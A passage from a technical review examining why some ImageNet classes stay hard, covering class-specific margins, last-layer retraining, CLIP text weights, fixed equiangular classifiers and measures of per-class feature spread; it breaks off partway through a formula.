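The constants τ and γ set the strength of the adjustment. In a 2023 test on long-tailed CIFAR-100, with the same features throughout, the additive version raised accuracy on rare classes from 13.9% to 30.9% and lowered it on frequent classes from 75.9% to 70.7%. The multiplicative version reached 29.5% on rare classes and 72.6% on frequent ones, and its average accuracy was slightly higher, at 50.8% against 49.6%.

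On balanced data with 1,000 classes, P_k is 0.001 for every class. The additive version then adds 6.9τ to every logit, which leaves their order unchanged. The multiplicative version first removes the small differences in length between vectors, then stretches them all by the same factor. Class-balanced sampling is identical to ordinary sampling, since q has no effect when all the n_j are equal. In Liu and Liu's formula for two classes with equal spread, the shift of the boundary depends on the logarithm of the ratio of class sizes, which is zero when the classes are the same size.

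With balanced data, retraining and learned scaling minimise nearly the same loss on the same images as the original training did. They could in principle still improve the classifier, because they fit the images rather than just apply a formula. But for fixed features, the cross-entropy loss is convex in the weights and biases, so training can't get stuck in a worse local minimum. If the original classifier had converged, a refit with the same objective and weight decay should produce about the same classifier.

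Zhu and colleagues make a similar point about losses that require a larger margin for rare classes. One of these, LDAM, sets the margin in proportion to P_k^(−1/4), which is 5.6 for every class of ImageNet. Such losses still require a margin on balanced data, but it is the same for "ostrich" as for "screen". To treat hard classes differently, a refit needs a measure of difficulty other than the number of images per class.

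### A margin set by the features

Zhu and colleagues (2026) take that measure from the features of each class. For class k, let μ_k be the mean of its training features and s_k² their average squared distance from that mean. The two combine into

a_k = ‖μ_k‖² + s_k²,

which equals the average squared length of the class's features. The margin of the class is then

γ_k = c × a_k^(1/3) / (average of a^(1/3) over all classes),

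where c is the average margin, which they chose from 1, 2 and 3. The loss for an image of class k is the usual cross-entropy, except that all the logits are first divided by γ_k. Dividing by a larger number shrinks the lead of the correct class, so the network must build up a larger lead to reach the same loss.

The cube root comes from a theorem that gives an upper bound on the test error. One term of the bound grows with the sum of a_k/γ_k² over all classes, so a class with long or scattered features contributes more unless its margin is larger. Making every margin very large would shrink this term but make the training loss hard to reduce, so Zhu and colleagues fix the average margin. The sum is then smallest when the derivative of a_k/γ_k² with respect to γ_k is the same for every class. This makes a_k/γ_k³ constant, so γ_k is proportional to the cube root of a_k.

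The correction is small. In the ImageNet measurements, the ratio of s_k to ‖μ_k‖ averages 0.33, so most of a_k comes from the length of the mean. If two classes have equally long means but ratios of 0.66 and 0.33, the more scattered class has a margin only about 9% larger. With an average margin of 2 and a single rival class, the compact class reaches a loss of 0.1 at a lead of 4.3, and the scattered class at 4.7.

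The larger margin also doesn't simply add weight to the scattered class. When the two logits tie, the loss pulls on an image of the scattered class with a strength of 0.24, compared with 0.26 for the compact class. The pull on the scattered class is stronger only when the correct class leads by more than about 2.6. The loss therefore mostly pushes correctly classified images further from the boundary, which may help with new images that land somewhat closer to it.

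#### The result on frozen features

For the frozen-feature test, Zhu and colleagues used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet with MoCo v2, a self-supervised method that needs no labels. They trained two linear classifiers on its features for 100 epochs, one with ordinary cross-entropy and the other with the per-class margins.

| Loss for the linear classifier | Average | Easy | Medium | Hard | Gap |
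|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.1 | 89.0 | 73.5 | 50.7 | 38.3 |
| With per-class margins | 72.4 | 89.6 | 74.8 | 52.7 | 36.9 |

The gap between hard and easy classes falls by 1.4 points, or just under 4% of its original size, compared with 41% to 51% on ImageNet-LT. The error rate falls from 49.3% to 47.3% for hard classes and from 11.0% to 10.4% for easy classes. In relative terms, easy classes improve slightly more, with a 5.5% reduction in error rate compared with 4.1% for hard classes.

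Accuracy rose in all three groups although the features stayed the same, so the ordinary classifier was not the best available, even for average accuracy. Differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the improvement, since the standard deviations over three runs were only about 0.1 to 0.3 points. The narrowing of the gap is less certain, because part of it may result from ranking and scoring the classes on the same test images.

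The conceded share is small, but the true share could be larger. The margins are designed to keep error on new images low across all classes, so the refit did not trade accuracy on easy classes for accuracy on hard ones. In the earlier example with unequal spreads, such a trade closed the whole gap and lowered average accuracy only slightly, but no published study seems to have tried it on MoCo v2's features.

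A gap of nearly 37 points on self-supervised features confirms that hard classes can arise even when the classifier isn't trained alongside the backbone. But a ResNet-50 that learned its features and classifier together would need its own refit, because the backbone also affects the result.

### When the features contain much more than the classifier uses

Refitting the final layer can make a large difference even when the classes are not the problem. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied networks that rely on misleading cues. Their main example is Waterbirds, a set of artificial photographs in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. Of the four combinations of bird and background, the largest has 3,498 training images and the smallest has 56. A network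 can classify most of the training images correctly using only the background.

The researchers froze the features of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 and fitted a new final layer to validation images with equal numbers of each combination of bird and background. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. On CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair and few of the blond people are men, accuracy on the worst group rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. The frozen features already contained the information needed to recognize the bird and the hair. In a separate test, a network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background classified only 38.4% of its worst combination correctly, but 94% when the researchers replaced the background with plain grey.

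The refit lowered average accuracy by about four points on each dataset, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. These averages weight the groups by their frequency in training, which favours a classifier that relies on the common background. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports that average accuracy generally stays close to that of ordinary training on the same two datasets and two text datasets. The main exception was discarding images until the classes were equally large, which left too few to learn from. According to *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), a class-balanced refit reaches nearly the same worst-group accuracy whether or not the first training was class-balanced. Kang and colleagues likewise found on long-tailed data that balancing matters much more for the final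 layer than for the features.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found a case that refitting the final layer could not fix. They stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a picture of a car or truck, so that the digit always matched the class in training. The frozen features did not hold enough information to tell cars from trucks reliably. They did hold enough when the digit matched the class in only 99% of the training images. A network may fail to learn a difficult feature if an easy one always predicts the class, and in that case the fault is in the backbone.

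Their ImageNet experiment falls between these extremes. When pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified by shape in only 21.4% of cases. Refitting its last layer on ImageNet pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%. Refitting the last layer therefore produced about a fifth of the gain from training the whole network. It also lowered accuracy on normal ImageNet pictures from 76.0% to 65.1%, though refitting on both normal and altered pictures lowered it only to 74.5%.

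Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They agreed that it can help the worst group, but found that the refitted classifier remains susceptible to misleading cues. A refit can only change how much weight each feature gets, so if one feature responds to both the bird and the water, no weight on it can remove the water's influence and keep the bird's.

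If a hard class such as "screen" fails mainly on unusual backgrounds, refitting the final layer may help, but only with images in which the background does not give away the class. A classifier refit on ordinary ImageNet pictures would rely on the background as the old one did.

The other lesson is to refit on images that the backbone has not seen. Kirichenko and colleagues got significantly better results with held-out images than with the training set. Training has already moved the features of the training images towards the right classes, so a new classifier has few mistakes to learn from. In the collapsed example from the k-NN test, only held-out images would show that B scatters more widely than A, so only a refit on them could correct the boundary.

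### Class weights made from text

CLIP is unusually well suited to comparing the effects of class weights and image features, because its class weights, like those of SigLIP 2, are text vectors that one can replace by changing a few words. The text vectors are all scaled to length 1, so they form a linear classifier with equal norms and no biases. Its errors must therefore come from the directions of these vectors or from the image features.

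In 2023, Shao, Shi and colleagues, in *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models*, found ten ImageNet classes with an accuracy of 0%, although the average was 64.1%. They used the bare class names as text. To find such classes without labels, they compared how well the pictures in each class match different texts:

matching margin of class i = average similarity to its own text − highest average similarity to another class's text

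If a class's margin is negative, its pictures match some other class's text better on average, and most of them are likely to be assigned to that other class. The method has no true labels, so it uses the network's predictions instead. For the 10% of classes with the lowest margins, the researchers asked GPT-3, a language model, to describe what the object looks like, and used the descriptions as additional text. They also gave more weight to phrases that produced better margins.

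| Text used for the class weights | Average | Worst 10 classes | Worst 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | 64.1 | 0.0 | 14.7 |
| "A photo of a …" | 66.8 | 3.2 | 20.9 |
| Many phrases, equal weight | 68.2 | 1.2 | 21.3 |
| Weighted phrases and descriptions | 67.7 | 5.2 | 24.0 |

(Accuracies in percent for CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder.)

The image features are the same in every row. Better text raised the worst hundred classes by 9.3 points and the average by 3.6, so the original text vectors caused at least that much of the error. In the last two rows, the worst hundred gained 2.6 points but the average lost about half a point. When Shao and colleagues added descriptions for more than about 30% of the classes, the worst ones stopped improving or became worse again, because the text for competing classes had improved too.

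Each row averages its own ten lowest class accuracies, so the worst ten classes may differ between rows. The increase from 0% to 5.2% could therefore mean that some classes improved a lot and others replaced them in the worst ten. Accuracy is still very low at 5.2%, and the weights may still cause the remaining errors, because text can only put a class's weight vector where the language encoder places it. The natural next test would be to fit a linear classifier to the same image features using labelled pictures.

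### Aiming a refit at the hardest classes

On balanced data, a refit meant to close the gap needs an objective that targets it. The refit could, for example, minimise the error of the worst class instead of the average error. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) works out how to weight the loss for this purpose when there are two classes and only the last layer is retrained. The best weights depend on class sizes and the ratio of features to images. Using them works better than the common practice of discarding images from the larger class, especially when data are scarce. The paper's two-class solution does not settle how to weight all of ImageNet's classes.

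For 1,000 classes, the closest evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who tried several existing training objectives on balanced ImageNet. They retrained the whole CLIP ResNet-50, so training could change the features as well as the final layer, unlike in a refit. Distributionally robust optimisation, which concentrates on the groups with the highest loss, raised accuracy on hard classes from 56.4% to 57.2% when the researchers treated each class as a group, while accuracy on easy classes fell by 0.1 points. Two methods that give more weight to misclassified images lowered accuracy on hard classes to 55.2% and 55.7%. Wrong labels are a plausible reason, because they are much more common among misclassified images, and the extra weight makes the network fit those labels more closely.

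The simplest refit of all leaves the weight vectors alone and changes only the 1,000 biases. No published study seems to report this for a network trained on the full, balanced ImageNet, but it takes little work. With 50 held-out training images per class, one measures each class's accuracy and repeats the update

new b_k = b_k + η × (average accuracy − accuracy of class k),

which raises the bias of classes below the average and lowers it for the others. The step size η should be small. An accuracy measured on 50 images has a standard error of six or seven points for a typical hard class, and a large step would mostly chase noise. Stopping after different numbers of updates gives a series of classifiers, and the untouched test images show how much average accuracy each point of the gap costs.

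Raising a hard class's bias is likely to cause large accuracy losses in other hard classes. Cui and colleagues found in 2024 that the probability wrongly assigned to hard classes comes mainly from images of other hard classes. If "screen" gets a higher bias, many of its gains will come at the expense of "monitor", which is also a hard class. In the earlier example with means one unit apart, such a shift lowered the average accuracy of the two hard classes. Biases can close the gap between the thirds only to the extent that hard classes lose images to easy ones. The confusion matrix gives the number of these images before any refitting.

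## Training with a fixed equiangular classifier

Refitting replaces the classifier only after the backbone has adapted to an earlier one. A more drastic test is to fix the class weights before training and train only the backbone, so that its features adapt to them. If all the weight vectors have the same length, every pair forms the same angle, and there are no biases, then a class's poor performance cannot be due to its weight vector being short or close to another class's. If some classes still do much worse than others, the cause must lie in the features, the images or the labels.

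The vectors that meet these conditions with the widest possible angle form a simplex ETF, the arrangement that neural collapse approaches on balanced data. In 2022, Yang and colleagues asked why a network should learn its classifier if we already know the best arrangement.

### Building the frame

Their formula for K classes and d features is

M = √(K/(K − 1)) × U × (I − (1/K) 11ᵀ)

Each column of M is the weight vector of one class. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and 11ᵀ is a K × K matrix of ones. For three classes, the calculation without U goes as follows.

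| Step | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give each class its own axis | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Subtract the average, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (0.667, −0.333, −0.333) | (−0.333, 0.667, −0.333) | (−0.333, −0.333, 0.667) |
| Multiply by √(3/2), or 1.225 | (0.816, −0.408, −0.408) | (−0.408, 0.816, −0.408) | (−0.408, −0.408, 0.816) |

The axes start out at right angles. Subtracting their average widens the angles between them and makes the vectors sum to zero, but it also shortens each one to 0.816. The multiplication restores the length to 1. The dot product of any two vectors is then −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees.

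The d × K matrix U maps these vectors into the network's feature space. Its columns are perpendicular unit vectors, so it preserves lengths and angles, and one can choose it at random.

Because the vectors add up to zero, each one is minus the sum of the others, so K vectors span only K − 1 dimensions. The three in the table, for example, lie in a plane. The network therefore needs at least K − 1 features. Cui and colleagues print this condition backwards, as d ≤ K − 1, which would rule out their own ResNet-50 with its 2,048 features and 1,000 classes.

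The formula needs at least K dimensions, because K columns with only K − 1 rows cannot all be perpendicular. With exactly K − 1 features, the frame can be constructed another way. For four classes and three features, the vectors (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), each divided by √3, point to the corners of a tetrahedron, and every pair has a cosine of −1/3.

### Fewer features than classes

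An ETF for ImageNet's 1,000 classes needs 999 features, but a ViT-B has only 768. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) analyses networks with between d + 2 and 2d classes, which for 768 features means 770 to 1,536. With that many classes, the smallest angle between any two vectors can be at most 90 degrees. One way to reach that limit is to give each class an axis and, when the axes run out, use their opposite directions. On ImageNet, 536 classes would then have an axis to themselves, and the other 464 would form 232 opposite pairs.

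The loss of angle from the 90.06 degrees of a full ETF is trivial, but the unequal angles do more damage to the test. Two classes at opposite ends of an axis are easier to separate than two at right angles, so someone has to decide which classes get the easier positions.

Alcala and colleagues also find which arrangements with no angle below 90 degrees have the lowest cross-entropy loss. In these, the classes split into K − d groups, each forming a small ETF perpendicular to all the others. A ViT-B on ImageNet would have 232 groups, with four or five classes each if the softmax temperature (a constant that divides the logits) is high enough. Classes in the same group would then be about 104 to 110 degrees apart.

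A non-linear layer can expand the 768 features to 1,000 before the fixed ETF, because it counts as part of the backbone. A linear layer would not work, because two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one. The learned layer and the ETF would together form an ordinary learned classifier, and the test would no longer hold the weights equal.

For a similar reason, an ETF does not help on frozen features. *An Impossibility Result for ETF Target Geometry* (2026) proves that a linear classifier calculated directly from given features makes the same predictions whether its targets are ETF vectors or ordinary labels. The ETF multiplies all of an image's scores by the same factor and shifts them by the same amount, so the highest-scoring class does not change. The ETF can make a difference only if the backbone trains with it.

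### Training the backbone towards fixed vectors

With fixed weights, cross-entropy still pulls an image's features towards the vector of the correct class and pushes them away from the others. Yang and colleagues argued in 2022 that the push is now unnecessary, since the correct vector is already where it should be. Their dot-regression loss keeps only the pull. If the features and the weight vectors all have length 1, it is

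loss = ½ (cos θ − 1)²

where θ is the angle between the features and the correct class's vector. It pulls the features towards that vector with a strength of 1 − cos θ, which falls to zero when the two line up.

As an invented example, take three classes whose classifier vectors lie in a plane, with "monitor" at 0 degrees, "screen" at 120 and "ostrich" at 240. A picture of a screen has features at 20 degrees, close to the "monitor" vector. Cross-entropy pulls the features towards "screen" with a strength of 0.78, and pushes them away from "monitor" with a strength of 0.66 and from "ostrich" with a strength of 0.12. The combined force points towards 142 degrees, 22 degrees away from the "screen" vector. Dot regression pulls towards exactly 120 degrees, with a strength of 1.17.

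#### Why class size stops mattering in theory

Yang and colleagues prove their main theorem for the same kind of simplified network in which Fang and colleagues found minority collapse. This network has no backbone, and its features can be chosen freely up to a limited length. With a fixed ETF, the loss is lowest when every image's features point exactly along its class's vector, however unequal the class sizes are.

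When the classifier weights are fixed, each image's loss depends only on its own features, so the optimization problem is the same for an image from a class of five as for one from a class of 5,000. Because the frame is symmetric, the best features have the same dot product with the vector of every incorrect class, and the loss pushes them away from all of those vectors equally. Those vectors add up to minus the correct vector, so the combined push is towards the correct one.

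In a real network, all images share a backbone, so improving the features for some can worsen them for others. To offset this in their long-tailed experiments, Yang and colleagues gave rarer classes longer weight vectors, which works like giving images from those classes more weight in the loss. The vectors in those runs therefore had equal angles between them but different lengths. On balanced data, the same rule makes the lengths equal too.

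Real features are also more constrained than the theory assumes. The features of a standard ResNet cannot be negative, while a randomly rotated weight vector has about as many negative entries as positive ones. By a rough calculation, the features can come no closer than about 45 degrees to such a vector. *Guiding Neural Collapse* (2024) describes a simple remedy, subtracting the average feature vector before applying the classifier. Yang and colleagues scaled the features to length 1 on small datasets, but this made training unstable on ImageNet, so they penalized long features there instead.

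### Results on long-tailed data

On ImageNet-LT, Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in 2022 with either a learned classifier and cross-entropy or a fixed ETF and dot regression.

| Passes through the training images | Learned classifier | Fixed ETF | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 34.6% | 41.8% | 7.2 |
| 120 | 41.9% | 43.2% | 1.3 |
| 150 | 42.5% | 43.8% | 1.3 |
| 180 | 44.3% | 44.7% | 0.4 |

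The ETF's advantage nearly disappears with longer training. Yang and colleagues explain that a learned classifier needs time to move its vectors apart, while the ETF's vectors are apart from the start. The final 44.7% is also well below the 49.5% that Kang and colleagues reached in 2019 by retraining the classifier on ordinary features, although with a different network.

Tests on CIFAR-10 separate the effect of the equiangular tight frame (ETF) from that of the loss. When the largest class had 50 times as many images as the smallest, replacing the learned classifier with an ETF while keeping cross-entropy raised accuracy from 77.6% to 79.5%. At a ratio of 200, the same change lowered accuracy from 66.8% to 60.4%, even though the theorem covers any ratio. An ETF trained with dot regression instead of cross-entropy beat a learned classifier by 4.6 points at that ratio. On balanced CIFAR-10,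 the ETF with cross-entropy scored 92.6% and the learned classifier 93.1%.

These are all average accuracies, so they do not show how much of the gain came from rare classes. In a later study, *All-around Neural Collapse for Imbalanced Classification*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained networks with the ETF and dot regression on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The class mean features remained clearly misaligned with the fixed weight vectors. The researchers also found that in ordinary long-tailed training, the mean features of rare classes crowd together, as the weight vectors do. Equally good weight vectors therefore did not ensure equally good features across classes.

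### Fixed classifiers on balanced ImageNet

Fixed classifiers predate the discovery of neural collapse. In *Fix your classifier*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2018) used them to save memory and computation. They gave each class a random vector perpendicular to all the others, scaled the features to length 1, and trained only the backbone, the biases and one number that multiplied all the logits. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 reached 75.3% with either a fixed or a learned classifier. DenseNet-169 reached 76.0% with a fixed classifier and 76.2% with a learned one. For ShuffleNet, a small network with more than half of its weights in the final layer, the scores were 65.4% and 65.9%. They also tried networks with 512 and 256 features, too few for 1,000 perpendicular vectors, and found no loss of final accuracy.

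*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) points out that with 1,000 classes, perpendicular vectors are practically an ETF. The 2018 experiment was therefore close to a test of a fixed ETF classifier, except that its learned biases could still favour some classes. It shows that learned directions add little or nothing to average accuracy on ImageNet. But two networks with the same average accuracy can differ widely in their accuracy gaps between classes, and Hoffer and colleagues did not report accuracy by class.

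In 2024, Cui and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101 on ImageNet with a fixed ETF classifier, following earlier implementations, and again found an extreme spread in accuracy across individual classes. They took this and the k-NN result as confirmation that the features cause the spread.

Unlike the network behind the k-NN probe, these two never had learned class weights. Unequal weights are therefore not necessary for a large gap.

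This experiment doesn't show how much of an ordinary network's gap comes from its classifier weights and how much from its features. Cui and colleagues show the result only as a plot, without the average accuracy or the means for easy and hard classes, so we don't know whether the ETF narrowed the original gap of 33.7 points or widened it. Even with those numbers, we would be comparing two different backbones. A backbone that trains towards fixed vectors may learn different features from one that trains with movable vectors, so refitting is a better way to test the features of the original network directly.

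A fixed ETF can also fail for reasons unrelated to hard classes. In *Guiding Neural Collapse*, five runs of a VGG network on balanced CIFAR-10 had test accuracies from 56.9% to 90.5% with a fixed ETF, compared with 89.1% to 91.5% with a learned classifier. The worst fixed-ETF run had a training accuracy below 60%. Anyone who ran the test only once could mistake failed training for a property of the classes. Repeating the test with several random starts and checking that average accuracy matches the ordinary network's helps prevent this mistake.

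### Collapse on training images and on test images

The theorem of Yang and colleagues describes where the features of training images end up, but accuracy depends on where the features of new images land. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that the features of the training images collapsed but those of the test images did not. Larger training sets made the test features more compact and the training features less so.

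They also gave a simple argument that full collapse on test images is impossible. If a network mapped every new image exactly to the point of its most probable class, it would be a perfect classifier, and their definition would require this even after training on ten images. Collapse on the training images does not guarantee accuracy on new ones, because one can construct a network that collapses perfectly on the training images and guesses at random on all others.

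*Guiding Neural Collapse* compares a learned classifier, a fixed ETF and a movable ETF on balanced ImageNet. The movable ETF rotates during training to stay as close as possible to the current class means. The table gives the median accuracy of a ResNet-50 over five runs of 200 epochs each.

| Classifier | Training images | Test images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 77.2% | 60.0% | 17.2 |
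| Fixed ETF | 83.1% | 61.5% | 21.6 |
| Movable ETF | 88.0% | 65.4% | 22.6 |

The fixed ETF gained 5.9 points on the training images but only 1.5 on the test images. Part of the test gain may come from faster convergence, as on ImageNet-LT. The paper mentions that an ordinary classifier with the same optimizer reached 65.5% after 350 passes in earlier work.

This difference is likely to matter most for hard classes. In the earlier example of a collapsed network, the class whose new images scattered twice as widely ended up 16 points behind, and perfectly equal weights would not have prevented that gap.

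Treating all classes equally is therefore not always best. *POUR* (2025) proves that the ETF maximises the smallest angle between class vectors, and that choosing the nearest class mean gives the lowest possible error if the features of all classes follow normal distributions with the same spread. Hard classes tend to violate the equal-spread condition because their features are more widely spread. An accuracy gap under a fixed ETF shows that equal weights do not produce equal accuracy, but it does not show whether unequal weights on the same features could. Refitting the last layer of the newly trained network with an objective that favours the hard classes would test this.

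Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem*, prove that in a fully collapsed network every class has the same average training loss, so a network whose class losses stay unequal cannot reach that state. With a fixed ETF, comparing the average training loss of each hard class with that of the easy classes can therefore help locate the problem. If the hard class's loss is clearly higher, the backbone has failed to align even the training images' features with the fixed classifier weights, perhaps because some images have wrong labels or look just like another class. If the losses are about the same but the hard class's test accuracy is low, the problem first appears on new images.

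### Look-alike classes and unequal angles

An ETF requires "screen" to be as far from "monitor" as from "ostrich". *Hypernym Bias* (2025) reports that ImageNet class means stay grouped by broader category until the end of ordinary training, although the grouping gradually fades. In an ETF test, the backbone has to be trained against this grouping. If that damages the features of look-alike classes, the test causes part of the gap it measures.

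In 2018, Hoffer and colleagues found that their fixed classifier worked for images but did poorly in a language model, which has to choose the next word from about 33,000. Random perpendicular vectors gave much worse results than learned ones. Fixed vectors from word2vec, an older method that places related words close together, did much better, with a perplexity of 81.2 compared with 74.1 for learned vectors (lower is better). They suggested that a classifier for words needs to reflect which words are related, and that highly correlated classes could cause the same difficulty in other tasks.

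In *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 with only two features on four CIFAR-10 classes: cat, dog, automobile and truck. The best arrangement of four classes in two dimensions is a cross, in which each class has one other class opposite it and two at right angles. With a learned classifier, cat and dog ended up next to each other in all five runs. They then fixed the classifier in each of the three possible arrangements. Accuracy was 89.95% with cat and dog opposite each other, and 91.90% and 92.13% in the two arrangements that placed them next to each other.

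Forcing similar classes apart lowered accuracy by about two points, but using only two features exaggerates the effect, because moving cat away from dog also moves it next to both vehicles. This trade-off does not arise with an ETF in 999 or more dimensions.

Results with more features are mixed. In 2022, Yang and colleagues tested their ETF with dot regression on 200 bird species, most of which look alike, using backbones pretrained on ImageNet. It scored 86.1% with a ResNet-50, compared with 85.5% for a learned classifier, and gained 0.8 points with both a ResNet-34 and a ResNet-101. On balanced CIFAR-100, however, *Guiding Neural Collapse* reported in 2024 that the fixed ETF was 3.3 points behind the learned classifier with a ResNet-50 and 4.8 points behind with a VGG network. The movable ETF, which also has equal angles, came within a point of the learned classifier in both cases. This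 suggests that fixing the frame's position did more harm on CIFAR-100 than keeping its angles equal.

Jiang and colleagues propose setting each class's weight vector to a running average of that class's features, instead of learning it or keeping it fixed. This lets similar classes stay close together. On CIFAR-100, with only ten features, the method performed about as well as a learned classifier. It suits a ViT-B because it works with any number of features, but it does not guarantee equal angles between the weight vectors.

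Much of the later work uses the ETF more loosely than the diagnosis requires. *Scalable Class-Incremental Learning Based on Parametric Neural Collapse* (2025) enlarges the ETF whenever new classes are added. *Angular Conditional Distillation* (2026), a method for training a small network to imitate a larger one, uses the ETF only as the starting point for the small network's classifier. Mao and colleagues (2026) used the ETF to guide a learned classifier for animal movements. Average per-class accuracy rose by 17.0 points for goats, 15.8 for cattle and 4.9 for horses, but their system also changed how the network computes its features, so the ETF may account for only part of the improvement.

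Nobody seems to have trained an ImageNet network with fixed classifier weights whose angles reflect class similarity and reported its accuracy for each class. CLIP's text vectors for the class names would be a convenient source of such weights. One could train three ResNet-50s on the same schedule, one with learned classifier weights, one with a fixed ETF and one with fixed text vectors. If the hard classes with close look-alikes do better with the text vectors than with the ETF, equal angles caused some of the gap in the ETF test. If a class does equally badly in all three networks, the arrangement of the weights is probably not the cause of its errors.

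## What distinguishes the features of hard classes

If a class does badly whether the weight vectors are learned, refitted or fixed, its features probably scatter widely, lie close to those of another class, or both. We can measure both properties from stored features, without using the classifier.

### Measuring spread and distance

The calculation starts from the class's mean features, μ_c. The covariance matrix

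Σ_c = average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over the images of class c

has each feature's variance on its diagonal and the covariances between features elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions along which the features vary without correlation, and its eigenvalues are the variances along those directions. The list of eigenvalues, from largest to smallest, is the class's spectrum.

If four images with two features each deviate from their mean by (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both features have a variance of 2.5, but the class is not equally wide in all directions. The eigenvalues of its covariance matrix are 4 along the diagonal (1, 1) and 1 along the diagonal (1, −1), so the class is twice as long as it is wide. This shape is not captured by either of two published measures of spread. Zhu and colleagues use the total variance, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues and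 is 5 here. Cui and colleagues use the length of the vector of variances, which is about 3.5 here.

A class's spread means little unless it is compared with the distance to other classes. Doubling every feature and halving every weight doubles the spread but changes no prediction. A more useful number is the distance from μ_c to the nearest other class mean, divided by the class's standard deviation in that direction. If the nearest mean in this example is four units from μ_c, the ratio is 2 when that mean lies in the direction (1, 1) and 4 when it lies in the direction (1, −1).

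The spread of a class's features should be measured on images the network did not train on. The features of training images may have partly collapsed, so a class that scatters widely on new images can look compact. In 2024 Kaushik and colleagues avoided this problem by using test images, altered training images, or the training images of networks that still misclassified some of them.

Held-out images are the safest choice, but ImageNet has only 50 test images per class. A covariance matrix calculated from 50 images has at most 49 eigenvalues above zero, even with 2,048 features, and the largest ones tend to be too high. Comparisons are therefore fair only between classes with the same number of images, and the total variance is more reliable than any single eigenvalue.

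### The evidence that hard classes spread more widely

In 2024 Cui and colleagues found that feature variance in a ResNet-50 rises from the easy classes of ImageNet to the hard ones. Zhu and colleagues found the same in 2026, and also found that the gap in variance between easy and hard classes widens steadily as a ResNet-50 trains. At least part of the gap therefore develops during training and is not simply a property of the images.

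Kaushik and colleagues made the most detailed measurements in 2024, using 11 pretrained networks. For each network, they calculated the correlation across the 1,000 classes between a class's accuracy and its largest eigenvalue, then its second largest, and so on. Classes with larger eigenvalues tended to have lower accuracy. The strongest correlation for each network averaged −0.69, ranging from −0.62 for a ResNet-18 to −0.78 for MLP-Mixer, a network without convolutions.

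Picking the strongest of many correlations flatters the result, but only slightly here. The researchers also fitted a curve to each class's whole spectrum,

i-th eigenvalue = a × i^(−b),

where a sets the overall size and b sets how quickly the eigenvalues shrink. The correlation of a with accuracy averaged −0.68, while that of b was practically zero. The amount of spread matters, then, and the rate at which it falls off does not.

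A correlation of −0.69 accounts for just under half of the variance in class accuracy. This figure may somewhat overstate the relationship, because the eigenvalues and the accuracies come from the same 50 images per class. If a class happens to have unusual test images, its spread rises and its accuracy falls. Measuring spread on half of the images and accuracy on the other half would remove this effect.

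Wrong labels can also produce the pattern. Suppose a class has a variance of 1 in some direction, and a tenth of its images really belong to a class whose mean is three units away. The mislabeled images add 0.1 × 0.9 × 3² = 0.81 to the variance, nearly doubling it. They also lower the network's measured accuracy when it classifies them correctly, because its answers don't match the wrong labels. It is worth recalculating the spread on images with checked labels before attributing it to the class's features.

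#### Comparing whole networks

Kaushik and colleagues also tested whether spread predicts which networks have large gaps. To compute an imbalance score for each network, they sorted the classes by a measure of spread, such as a, and divided the 100th value by the first. They also computed a relative gap by subtracting the mean accuracy of the worst 100 classes from that of the best 100 and dividing the result by the network's average accuracy. The correlation between the two across the 11 networks was 0.90.

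With only 11 networks, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.65 to 0.97. A bigger problem is that the relative gap, which we calculated from the published accuracies, has a correlation of −0.99 with average accuracy over the same networks. For example, the relative gap is 0.86 for the ResNet-18, which has an average accuracy of 69.8%, and 0.60 for the ResNet-101, which has 81.9%. Any score that tracked average accuracy would therefore predict the gap too, so the correlation of 0.90 is weak evidence that imbalance in spread, in particular, is responsible.

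Another of their tests is more convincing because it compares each class with itself. The researchers made 16 altered versions of ImageNet, for example with blur or artificial snow, and measured each class's spread and accuracy on every version. The two were related to a statistically significant degree for 79% of the classes. Differences between classes in their labels or breadth can't explain that. But blur could still both spread out the features and destroy useful detail, without one causing the other.

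#### Other geometric measures

*Delving into Semantic Scale Imbalance* (2022) measures the volume that a class's features occupy, which is related to the product of the eigenvalues. Kaushik and colleagues (2024) found that volume alone predicts class accuracy less well than their own measures, but that a version corrected for the distances between classes does about as well as theirs. This is a reason to record distance along with spread.

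More recently, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Bias Formation in Deep Neural Networks*, related class accuracy to three properties of the cloud of features: its intrinsic dimension, its curvature and its number of holes. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which an image's features can vary locally. A simple estimate uses the distances r_1 to r_k from an image to its k nearest neighbours:

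dimension = −1 / [average of ln(r_j / r_k)]

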